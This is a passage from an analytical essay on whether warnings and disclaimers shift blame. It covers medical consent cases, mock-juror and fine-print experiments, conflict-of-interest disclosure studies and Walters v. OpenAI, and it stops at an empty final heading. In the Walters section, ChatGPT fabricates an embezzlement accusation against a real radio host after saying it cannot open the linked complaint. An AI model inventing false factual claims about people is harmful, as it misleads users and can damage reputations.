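Four years later, the same court considered the related question of whether jurors may hear that an injury is a known complication if they do not hear that the patient was warned about it. Evan Shikora had cut Lanette Mitchell's colon while opening her abdomen for a keyhole hysterectomy, and she sued only for negligence. The trial judge excluded evidence of her consent but let witnesses testify that bowel injury is a known risk of the operation. The jury found for the doctors.

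The Superior Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that the fact that an injury is a known complication does not show whether this surgeon was careful. In June 2019 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed that decision and reinstated the verdict.

Much of the argument depended on the defence's expert, who explained that surgeons often cannot see what lies behind the abdominal lining when they make the first cut. He testified that he had handled more than 8,000 cases and held his breath every time. He also conceded that a bowel injury alone is little indication of the standard of care. The majority thought jurors needed this kind of testimony because without it they might assume that a bad result proves the surgeon was careless. It accepted that some might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a negligent injury as an ordinary complication, and it relied on trial judges to guard against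 that with clear instructions.

Mitchell reasonably replied that studies of complications do not usually separate injuries caused by careless surgeons from the rest. If negligence caused some of the bowel injuries in the statistics, a jury cannot infer from those statistics that careful surgeons cause them too. The court treated this as a reason for jurors to give such studies less weight, but not as a reason to exclude them.

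Wecht (2019) agreed with the result in *Mitchell v. Shikora* but argued for a stricter rule that would keep consent forms out of a trial when consent is not at issue, even as a convenient list of risks. Experts and the defendant can testify about the risks instead. He compared consent evidence to a dash of ink in a can of milk, which nobody can strain out.

Jurors may find the distinction harder to maintain than judges do. Many jurors have had an operation or know somebody who has. If they hear that bowel injury is a known risk of a hysterectomy, they may well assume that the surgeon mentioned it and that the patient signed something.

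Defence lawyers seem to value consent evidence for much the same effect that the judges fear. Marshall Dennehey's *Supreme Court’s Impact on Informed Consent Defenses*, a law firm's commentary on *Brady*, argues that the information helps jurors to understand and accept a complication, especially one that the patient had accepted. The firm's *Consider leaving informed consent claims in your case to bolster your defense* advises documenting carefully what doctors explain to patients. Its title also suggests leaving in a patient's claim that she was not properly informed, which makes her consent relevant again. Experiments are a better guide than lawyers' beliefs to what jurors do.

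### The PSA test and the doctor's notes

The best-known experiment grew out of a lawsuit over prostate cancer screening. The PSA test measures a protein in the blood, and a high level can be a sign of cancer. Screening is controversial because it detects many tumours that would never have caused trouble, and treating them can leave men incontinent or impotent.

In 1999 Daniel Merenstein, then a doctor in training in Virginia, discussed the pros and cons of a prostate cancer test with a 53-year-old patient, who declined it. Merenstein recorded the conversation. Another doctor later ordered the test without any discussion, and the patient turned out to have prostate cancer. He sued and denied that the earlier discussion took place. Two doctors testified for the patient that the standard in Virginia was to perform the test, not to discuss its uncertainties. The jury cleared Merenstein but found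 his residency programme liable, although he had followed national guidelines (Durand, Moulton and colleagues, 2015, *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?*).

Barry, Wescott and colleagues (2008) put a case like this to members of the public in *Reactions of Potential Jurors to a Hypothetical Malpractice Suit*. As Durand and colleagues describe the design, the researchers divided 47 people, aged 20 to 70, into six groups and asked them to act as jurors. Three groups heard that the doctor's notes did not mention any discussion of the test. The other three heard that he had clearly documented a discussion, after which the patient declined the test. All six groups then watched a video decision aid, which explains the options and helps patients weigh them. They voted again, imagining that the patient had watched it before deciding and that the doctor had noted this.

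| What the jurors had to consider | Groups | Found that the doctor met the standard of care |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion in the notes | First three | 17% |
| Discussion in the notes | Other three | 72% |
| Video decision aid, also in the notes | All six | 94% |

Eighty-three percent found that the doctor had fallen short, and the other 17% did not. One of the 83% explained the vote with the words "Not documented, not done."

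That remark points to the main difficulty in using this experiment as evidence about warnings. The first two versions differ in whether the doctor had written down a shared decision, not in whether the patient had heard about a risk. Jurors who saw no note may have concluded that the conversation never happened, or thought less of the doctor for keeping poor notes. The note also recorded the patient's refusal of the test, and a refusal might shift blame more than a warning does. In the product experiments, by contrast, Laughery and colleagues changed the label and kept the user's actions the same.

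The jump to 94% is also ambiguous. The video taught the jurors why some men decline a PSA test, so they may have changed their minds about the test rather than about the patient's responsibility. They had also already voted once, and no group voted a second time without seeing the video.

The share of jurors who found that the doctor had caused harm fell from 61% without the note to 23% with it. It fell because fewer jurors faulted the doctor when there was a note, and the question about harm was only for jurors who had already found substandard care. The note could not affect whether an earlier test would have saved the patient. If both figures are shares of everyone in the groups, then among jurors who faulted the doctor, about three-quarters found harm without a note and about four-fifths with one.

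Durand and colleagues gave the experiment 10 out of 26 points for quality. They warned of a high risk of selection bias and noted that jurors in a real trial would have heard experts disagree about the standard of care. They concluded that nobody in the field could yet tell whether shared decisions reduce lawsuits. Benjamin Moulton worked on both the experiment and the review, and a disclosure in an article by Moulton and Staples King records that he had advised a foundation that creates decision aids. These connections do not invalidate the results, but replication by unconnected researchers would be stronger evidence.

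*A Decision Aid May Offer Liability Protection for a Bad Obstetrical Outcome* (2018), a later study, used mock trials about a different kind of case, in which a woman who has had a caesarean attempts a vaginal birth and it goes badly. It reports that a decision aid also protected the obstetrician.

### Experiments on the conversation itself

Two larger experiments varied what happened between doctor and patient. Relias Media's *Shared Decision-Making in ED Mitigates Malpractice Risk*, a trade article for hospital emergency departments, discusses one by Schoenfeld and colleagues. The researchers recruited 804 American adults online and randomly assigned each to a version of a story about a missed diagnosis. Depending on the version, the doctor made the decision without involving the patient, shared it briefly or shared it thoroughly. The decision and the bad outcome were the same in every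 version.

Among participants who read about a case with no shared decision, 41% planned to contact a lawyer, compared with 12% when there was a brief discussion and 11% when there was a thorough one. Participants were also less likely to fault the doctor after either kind of discussion.

The figures of 12% and 11% are similar, just as the quality of a label made little difference in the product experiments when each participant saw only one version. A hurried doctor could draw an unfortunate lesson from this. The trade article openly presents sharing uncertainty as attractive because, by weighing the options, "the patient shoulders some responsibility for the decision."

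Effects were much smaller in Denmark. For *Does greater patient involvement in healthcare decision-making affect malpractice complaints?* (2021), Birkeland, Bismark and colleagues invited 22,288 men to take a survey, and 6,756 responded. Each man read one of 30 versions of a story about the PSA test, which combined five styles of decision-making with two decisions (test or no test) and three outcomes (no cancer, treatable cancer or untreatable cancer). The men then rated how likely they would be to claim compensation and to complain about the doctor, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

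The average was 2.16 when the doctor left the patient out of the decision, 2.03 when he gave neutral information, and 2.00 when the two fully shared the decision with a decision aid. These differences are statistically reliable in such a large sample, but small compared with the effect of the outcome. When the doctor decided against the test on his own, the average rose from 1.76 if the patient turned out to have no cancer to 2.52 if the patient had untreatable cancer.

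Involving the patient mattered more in the worst case, where he was not tested and his cancer proved untreatable. Among men who read about this case, the average inclination to complain was 2.52 when the patient was not involved, 2.39 when he received neutral information and 2.19 when he shared the decision. The highest average in the study, 2.58, came when the doctor gave the patient information but suggested skipping the test, and the cancer then proved untreatable. That is, if anything, slightly higher than the average when the patient received no information. So informing patients does not always protect a doctor, because advice that turns out badly can cancel the benefit.

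Birkeland and colleagues come closest to testing disclosure when they compare neutral information with no involvement, but their informed patient also made the choice himself. Both large experiments concern a missed diagnosis or a screening test. No published experiment appears to have varied only whether a surgeon disclosed a particular complication and then measured how much people blamed the surgeon. The effect that worried the judges in *Brady* is therefore plausible but untested.

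### What patients learn from consent forms

*Trial of Labor/Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery* is a model consent form from Medical Mutual Insurance Company of Maine, which insures doctors against malpractice claims. By signing it, the patient states that she understands the risks, benefits and alternatives, and that the decision to attempt a vaginal birth "is entirely mine." Her signature helps a doctor prove that the discussion took place, but it is weak evidence that she understood, because she can sign without being able to name a single risk.

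Durand and colleagues report that when Bottrell and colleagues analysed hospital consent forms, they found that the forms did not consistently describe the risks and that most served merely to authorise treatment. Durand and colleagues add that many clinicians equate informed consent with the signature and make little effort to check whether the patient has understood. Like unread contract terms and medical disclaimers in AI answers, such forms can be in place without anyone having learned anything from them.

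Pope (2022) goes further in *Patient Decision Aids Improve Patient Safety and Reduce Medical Liability Risk*, calling fifty years of informed consent doctrine an abject catastrophe and maintaining that most patients lack even a minimal understanding of their treatment options. He is campaigning for a remedy, and his judgement is sweeping for a field that ranges from flu jabs to heart surgery. Bottrell and colleagues' analysis is more specific, but it measures what the forms contained, not what patients remembered or understood. Neither source gives a reliable figure for how many patients understand the form they sign.

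### Discussion and decision aids

Patients can still be informed when the consent form is bad, because consent is supposed to be a conversation that the form only records. Decision aids can improve that conversation. Durand and colleagues cite a 2014 Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues as evidence that, compared with usual practice, sharing decisions can increase patients' knowledge, give them more realistic expectations and leave them less undecided. The juror studies could not provide this kind of evidence that patients were informed.

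The benefit is not automatic, however. In one American trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,485 women with a previous caesarean to a decision tool on a tablet or usual care. In the interview *Effect of Support Tool on Rates of Trial of Labor*, one of the researchers reports no statistically significant difference between the groups in knowledge, satisfaction or any other measure of decision quality. Decision quality was good in both groups, so the tool may have had little left to improve. It may do more for patients whose usual care includes less explanation.

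Much also depends on the clinician who hands over the material. Stapleton and colleagues observed British maternity clinics that used evidence-based leaflets to help women make informed choices. Durand and colleagues report that obstetricians tended to play down or omit the risks of interventions, and some were not interested in hearing the patient's view. Women described feeling bullied into tests and procedures. A leaflet in the file would have made their consent look better informed than it was.

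Some lawyers believe fuller information would help both sides. In PLUS's *Tell them more* (2025), lawyers who have defended hundreds of obstetrical cases propose telling pregnant women about the emergencies that can arise during labour. They think patients sue partly because they did not realise what the staff were dealing with. But the lawyers' experience comes from women who sued, so they had little chance to see how many equally unprepared women never went to a lawyer.

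A few governments have tied legal protection or payment to better methods of informing patients. Under a 2007 law in Washington State, doctors who use a certified decision aid to share the decision with the patient get extra protection against claims that they failed to inform the patient. This gives them a reason to use something better than a form, but it rewards using the aid whether or not the patient understands. Pope wants malpractice insurers to offer such doctors lower premiums. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, already requires shared decisions with a decision aid for certain treatments. But Pope (2025), in *Medicare Mandates for Shared Decision Making with Patient Decision Aids*, acknowledges that nobody can know without further testing whether this requirement protects patients or saves money.

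## Contract fine print and disclosed conflicts of interest

A surgeon is supposed to talk a patient through the risks on a consent form, but nobody does this for the terms of a credit card or an online shop, and hardly any customers read them. *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) cites research on 120,545 visits to online shops, in which 55 users, or about one in 2,200, opened the terms and conditions. Those users spent a median of 29 seconds on a document several pages long. Customers therefore learn almost nothing from fine print when they agree to it, but it may still protect the company that wrote it.

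### Blame for terms that nobody reads

Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who teaches law and psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether people blame a consumer less if the contract is too long to read. She recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They read about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. The contract was 2 pages long in one version and 15 in the other. Every participant read both versions in random order, and the main comparison used only the version each person read first.

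When the contract was 2 pages long, 76% of participants thought it reasonable to expect Kevin to read it, but only 34% thought so when it was 15 pages long. Yet the two groups blamed him almost equally. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that he was to blame was 5.48 for the short contract and 5.28 for the long one, and more than 80% in each group agreed that he had consented to the fee. More than 90% also thought companies should explain fees in some other way, and over 80% wanted to ban hidden fees like this one.

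This result is hard to reconcile with the Path Model of Blame. People who think it unreasonable to expect Kevin to read 15 pages seem to deny that he was obliged to, and the model predicts no blame for an unintended harm when there was no obligation. Wilkinson-Ryan considers whether people take the same strict view as contract law, in which anyone who enters a transaction accepts the risk of its terms. When participants could compare the two versions, they blamed Kevin less for ignoring the long contract, but only by 0.78 points, while their view of whether he could reasonably have read it shifted by 2.31 points. Similarly, in the product-label experiments, label quality affected blame only when participants saw two labels side by side.

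In a second study, with 149 people, Wilkinson-Ryan found that people were more inclined to say a customer had consented to a contract term if the customer later suffered a loss. In one story, Jill buys a car without reading the detailed warranty, which excludes damage from vandalism. Half the participants also learned that somebody later scratched the car with a key. Average agreement that Jill had consented to the exclusion was 4.66 without the scratch and 5.55 with it, although the scratch could not change what she had agreed to when she bought the car. In a parallel story about home insurance and a collection of baseball cards, agreement rose from 4.80 to 5.20, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people like to think of the market as fair, so when a customer suffers a loss they look for a reason why it was the customer's own doing.

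They also think they would have been more careful. In a third study, 120 people estimated that they would read about 65% of a three-page credit card contract and that the average consumer would read 33%. They expected to spend 10.6 minutes on it. That estimate looks optimistic beside a median of 29 seconds, although reading a credit card contract is not the same as shopping online. People who believe they would have found the $5 fee can blame Kevin without feeling they are condemning themselves.

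Every version of Kevin's contract contained the fee, so the study cannot show how much of the blame came from the fine print and how much he would have received anyway. Separating the two requires a comparison with a contract that does not mention the fee.

### Fine print that contradicts a promise

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, made this comparison in stories where the seller had also lied. In the first story, a salesperson offers William a payment plan for a new car "without incurring any fees" and shows him a flyer for "Frank's No Fee Financing". William signs without reading. The contract includes a $2.99 fee for every payment, which adds up to several hundred dollars over five years. The researchers adapted the story from a 2015 case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, in which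 the company refunded $1.5 million and waived another $1 million in fees.

Two groups of 57 people judged the story, one recruited from Mechanical Turk and the other made up of students and alumni of the Harvard and Yale law schools. Among the laypeople, 84% expected a court to make William pay, compared with 51% of the legally trained group, and 62% thought he had consented to the fees, compared with 38%. The two groups did not differ significantly on fairness, and only 32% of the laypeople thought it would be fair to make him pay. Many laypeople must therefore have believed that the law would enforce a fee they considered unfair.

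Furth-Matzkin and Sommers consider this belief mistaken, because a victim of such a lie in the United States is likely to have a legal remedy whatever the contract contains. They give the example of Vertrue, a marketing company that sold memberships by telephone as "risk-free" while its fine print allowed it to keep charging customers' credit cards. Vertrue eventually had to repay nearly $30 million to more than 500,000 people. But laypeople seem to be exaggerating a real effect, since consumers sometimes lose these cases. In *Davis v. G.N. Mortgage Corporation* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against borrowers who had believed a loan officer's false description of a penalty, reasoning that they could have read the documents. Half of the legally trained participants also expected William to lose.

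In the second study, the researchers asked 100 laypeople to imagine themselves as the customer in a similar story and write down how they would respond. The seller lied about the fees in both versions, but the contract mentioned them in only one. When the contract mentioned the fees, 73% would simply have paid and 10% would have sought a legal remedy. When it didn't, 15% would have paid and 57% would have sought a legal remedy. Complaints to the company or similar steps were also more common without the fine print (32% versus 8%). Few people in either group planned to warn others or post a bad review.

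Some of this difference may reflect sound judgement rather than people overestimating the legal force of fine print. A company that charges a fee missing from its own contract has broken the contract as well as lied, so the customer has a stronger case.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's third study, with 151 people, added a version in which the contract contained the fee and nobody had lied. Each participant read about a car loan, a mortgage and an "unlimited" telephone plan that had a limit of 1,000 minutes a month, and rated how obligated the customer was to pay. When the fine print was present, the lie made no significant difference in any of the stories. For the telephone plan, the average rating was 4.90 out of 7 with a lie and fine print, 4.83 with fine print alone, and 2.14 with a lie and no fine print. Participants also described what they would do in the customer's place. The table shows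 the share who would have taken some action, such as complaining or suing.

| Story | Seller lied, no fine print | Seller lied, fine print | No lie, fine print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 65% | 38% | 35% |
| Telephone plan | 69% | 52% | 25% |
| Mortgage | 63% | 26% | 23% |

In all three stories, fewer people would have acted when the contract contained the fee. Whether the seller had also lied made little difference for the car loan and the mortgage, but for the telephone plan, a lie doubled the share of people who would act. The researchers' conclusion that deception makes little difference therefore fits people's judgements about the contract better than it fits their plans to act.

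### How a clause can deter a claim without a court

Some contracts disclaim the company's liability for injuries, even where a court would probably not enforce the disclaimer. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite a 1997 study by Dennis Stolle and Andrew Slain, who found that consumers are reluctant to bring well-founded lawsuits when their contracts contain such disclaimers.

Suppose a gym's contract excludes liability for all injuries, but the state's courts do not enforce such clauses against customers hurt by a company's carelessness. A treadmill that the gym failed to repair throws a member off and breaks her wrist. She reads the contract for the first time, finds the clause and assumes she gave up her right to sue. She may also blame herself for not reading it before she joined. If she never calls a lawyer, no judge will examine the clause, and the gym has no reason to remove it.

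A disclaimer that nobody opens in advance can therefore still protect a company if the customer opens it after the harm. The company can also point it out then, as an employee does in the telephone story by referring an angry customer to the policy she clicked through months earlier. The courts' refusal to enforce a clause helps only people who bring a claim. Wilkinson-Ryan (2017), in *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, argues that the mere presence of fine print discourages reasonable challenges to unfair deals, contrary to the common view that unread terms are at worst harmless.

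One possible remedy is to teach consumers the law. In their fourth study, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told participants about laws against deceptive selling. This changed what people thought of the contracts but did not eliminate the effect of the fine print. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, criticised them for being drawn to yet another mandatory disclosure, but agreed with them that public authorities may have to enforce the rules because customers will not.

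These experiments are limited because nobody lost any money. Participants described what they would do, and the researchers suspect that some overstated their willingness to complain or post reviews. The sums were also small enough that many people might reasonably have decided not to bother. Someone with a serious injury is more likely to see a lawyer, who would know that the clause was weak. AI companies also limit their liability in their terms of use, which might similarly discourage a user who had received harmful advice, but none of these studies included a chatbot.

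### The jar-of-coins experiment

A disclaimer could also affect the person who gives it. The best evidence comes from research on conflicts of interest, which arise when an adviser's personal interests diverge from their professional duty to the client. A surgeon, for example, may earn more by recommending an operation. The usual remedy is for the adviser to disclose the conflict to the client, who is then supposed to treat the advice with more caution.

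Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this remedy with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars in turn, and the others were advisers. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators did not know the range and saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, after reading an adviser's written suggestion.

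Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. The payment fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error and reached zero once the error exceeded $5. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they did best when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned money only if the estimator guessed too high. They received $1 if the guess was between 50 cents and $1 too high, and up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Only half of the estimators with such an adviser were told about the conflict, in a note in large bold type directly under the suggestion, which explained that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

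Advisers also recorded a private estimate of each jar and could earn up to $2 for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they told the estimator. At the end, the researchers paid everyone for one randomly chosen round, plus a fixed $7.50.

The average jar held $18.16. The table shows the averages for the three conditions.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
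|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested values that averaged $3.32 above their private estimates. Disclosing the conflict to the estimators raised that gap to $7.10 and the average suggestion from $20.16 to $24.16.

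Estimators, whom disclosure was meant to protect, did not correct for this adequately. With disclosure, the gap between the suggestion and their guess widened by about $2.50, which was less than the rise in the suggestions and not statistically significant. Their average error grew by $1.55. They earned less and the advisers earned more, although both changes fell just short of statistical significance (p = .052 and p = .07).

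With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16, although individual guesses missed by more on average. Most people underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice pushed the guesses up towards the right level, and an estimator who sensibly marked the advice down could end up further from the truth. To deal with this problem, the researchers also scored the guesses as if the private estimates of the advisers paid for accuracy were the true values. On this measure too, estimators made larger errors and earned significantly less when they knew about the conflict.

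Cain also describes a follow-up with 261 people that avoids the problem. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. This time each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. Estimators now marked the advice down significantly when they knew about the conflict, and this tended to make their guesses more accurate. But the overall effects on pay were similar to the first experiment's.

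People find it hard to ignore a number even after a warning about it. In an unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the source of the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others received a boilerplate notice that the source might have been trying to influence them one way or another. The misleading figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the notices made a significant difference. The specific warnings did no better than the boilerplate, perhaps because students who knew the direction of the bias still didn't know its size.

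### Moral licensing

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the estimator to subtract a few dollars from the suggestion adds a few dollars in advance. An adviser can do this without any change in conscience.

The other is moral licensing, the sense that having given a warning permits less care afterwards. Most advisers want to earn money but would feel guilty about misleading somebody. Once the estimator knows about the conflict, exaggeration can seem fair, and the adviser feels less guilty. Similarly, participants in Monin and Miller (2001) were more likely to act on racist or sexist stereotypes after being given a chance to show that they were not prejudiced.

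Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing both predict higher suggestions, so the coin-jar results cannot show which is responsible. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both in further studies and still concluded that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice. Removing the adviser's gain from offsetting the client's caution should stop strategic exaggeration, but an adviser who feels licensed could become careless even then.

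### Replications and replies

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated and extended the experiment and reached a more qualified conclusion. Disclosure may help laypeople when the adviser knows little more than they do, but it can hurt them when the adviser knows much more, because people who distrust an expert have to rely on their own knowledge, which may be poor. Robertson also found that disclosure may hurt people whose adviser has a conflict but gives unbiased advice, presumably because they discount good advice. Disclosure worked better when an unbiased adviser was also available, although people were poor judges of when they needed one.

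Another objection is that students who advise strangers about coins have no reputation to lose. Deck and Tracy therefore ran a coin-jar experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Sunita Sah, who studies professional advice, has found that disclosure makes advisers more careful under some conditions. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), she argues that disclosure can remind advisers of their duty to the client. Where the norm of putting the client first is strong, as in medicine, disclosure can make their advice less biased. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sah and Loewenstein, found that advisers who had a choice tended to avoid conflicts of interest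 if they would have to disclose them. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment had no such choice, because the researchers set their pay.

Disclosure can also put pressure on clients. Research by Sah and colleagues indicates that people may trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it. A patient who knows that her surgeon earns more if she has the operation might worry that refusing would look like an accusation.

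Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might soften the harmful effects of disclosure. They argue that the experiments with favourable results are often unrealistic because they make it unusually clear that the adviser is lying. A real doctor with a conflict is more likely to be sincerely biased, which is harder for a patient to notice or correct. This is reasonable, but the coin-jar experiment is also artificial, since its advisers met no clients and belonged to no profession.

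These findings are about people, so applying them to AI companies is an inference. The advisers disclosed a financial reason to mislead, whereas OpenAI's notice under ChatGPT is only about the chatbot making mistakes. The advisers were also individuals who could change their advice within minutes, while a company's decisions pass through many employees. If moral licensing did affect an AI company, its staff might put less effort into correcting wrong drug doses once a notice was in place. Strategic exaggeration might mean training a chatbot to sound more confident because users had been told to doubt it. Maitra and colleagues object that chatbots answer confidently above a notice about mistakes, but this doesn't show that the notice caused the confidence. None of these experiments measured a company's behaviour before and after it added a disclaimer, or tested whether a language model gives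 worse advice in an answer that contains a caveat.

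## Walters v. OpenAI: a chatbot disclaimer as a legal defence

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated a claim that he had embezzled money. Unlike the customers in the fine-print studies, who had signed a contract, Walters took no part in the conversation, yet OpenAI's warnings to the user who did helped defeat his lawsuit. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, describes *Walters v. OpenAI* as the first defamation suit against an AI developer over a "hallucinated" answer, meaning one the model made up.

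Walters sued in Georgia, where, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about him to someone else, that the defendant was sufficiently at fault, and that he is entitled to damages. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County found that Walters had failed on all three. She granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) describes the three grounds as independent, so any one would have been enough to defeat his claim.

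### What ChatGPT made up

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigations into the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, received a press release about the lawsuit the same day, with a link to the complaint, the document setting out SAF's accusations. Riehl decided to have ChatGPT summarise the complaint.

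Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only the link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, Riehl tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary. In that summary, SAF was suing Walters, supposedly its treasurer and chief financial officer, for defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. In reality, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

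In Walters's account, reported in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, ChatGPT first gave a summary, then a paragraph of the imaginary complaint when Riehl asked for one, and then the full text, with a wrong case number. When Riehl asked for news coverage, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information about reports on the case.

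Riehl had the real complaint and looked at it during the exchange. The ABA Journal reports that he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and that he never published it. He had been a friend of Walters for more than a decade. In California Insider's *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation*, Walters recalls that Alan Gottlieb of SAF, whom Riehl had called to check the accusation, told him about it by telephone two days later.

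### The warnings Riehl saw

OpenAI had warned Riehl in several places. It displayed a notice at sign-up or login that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information. He accepted the terms of use, which included a passage on accuracy, when he opened his account in January 2023 and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the incident. The sentence "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" appeared below the box where he typed his questions. Willison considered this wording a massive understatement.

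These were all blanket disclaimers. The replies about internet access and the knowledge cutoff were closer to specific caveats, because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt this particular summary. ChatGPT could not open the complaint, which SAF had filed long after the September 2021 cutoff. But ChatGPT undermined those caveats by producing the summary anyway, and a user who knew less about the software might have concluded that the third attempt had worked. An expert for OpenAI argued that the inconsistency helped the company's case, testifying that the output "contained clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", but red flags protect someone in Walters's position only if the reader notices them.

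Riehl had used ChatGPT for months, partly to write first drafts of articles, and had seen it give what he called "flat-out fictional" responses. He testified that he knew this answer was false, and OpenAI stressed that he also knew he had to check ChatGPT's answers.

### How a reasonable reader would take the words

Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff or actual events in which he participated". The law firm Loeb & Loeb quotes this test in its summary of the ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Courts use the test to separate accusations from jokes, satire and fiction. In a well-known example, a magazine's parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell was offensive, but no reader could take it as a report of something he had done. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that courts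 also give the reader "time for reflection", so a reader's initial alarm is not enough to make a statement defamatory.

Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary, given the disclaimers, ChatGPT's remarks about its own limits, and Riehl's experience of getting fictional answers. She concluded that such a reader would not have believed that the output stated actual facts about Walters "without attempting to verify it" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). She also noted that Riehl himself did not believe it.

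The step from "needs checking" to "does not state facts" is open to challenge. A reporter will check a tip from an unreliable source before believing it, but the tip is still a factual claim. Readers don't check a parody for accuracy because it isn't presented as fact. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters's lawyers made a related argument that research tools are not works of fiction, that users reasonably expect the tools' output to be factual, and that a jury should at least decide the question.

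Four months before the ruling, AEI wrote that under OpenAI's "we-warned-you argument", users would have to treat ChatGPT's output as fiction for the purposes of defamation law. It is odd to treat a summary of a court document as fiction. OpenAI's own expert said that a language model can summarise the key findings of a report if the user supplies the text.

OpenAI argued separately that no reasonable person could take the output as factual and that Riehl did not. Riehl's disbelief is a firmer basis for the ruling, because a false accusation damages someone's reputation through the people who believe it. Riehl was the one person who received this accusation from ChatGPT, and he was a friend of Walters with the real complaint at hand. A ruling on this basis leaves open what would happen with a more trusting reader.

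### Fault and damages

Courts judge fault by comparing the defendant with a reasonable publisher of similar skill and experience. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done or how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors. Judge Cason also treated OpenAI's many disclosures about hallucinations as evidence that it had not been negligent.

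Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the system made things up. Cason rejected this as a demand for strict liability, reasoning that it would make the developer of a large language model liable for every mistaken output, however careful the developer had been.

Because Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, he had to prove actual malice rather than just negligence. In American defamation law, actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. According to AEI, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received would probably be false. The company's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough.

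This reasoning favours companies that publish disclaimers. On the Path Model of Blame, the foresight that a disclaimer reveals should count against the company. In *Walters*, the court instead treated the disclaimers as a sign of care. OpenAI knew that its chatbot would sometimes make false claims about people, but that knowledge was too general to show malice in any particular claim. Goldman sees a further advantage for OpenAI in the negligence test, since a company of its size more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge its care.

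The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. The law sometimes presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as Georgia requires. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had not been harmed.

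### How much the disclaimers achieved

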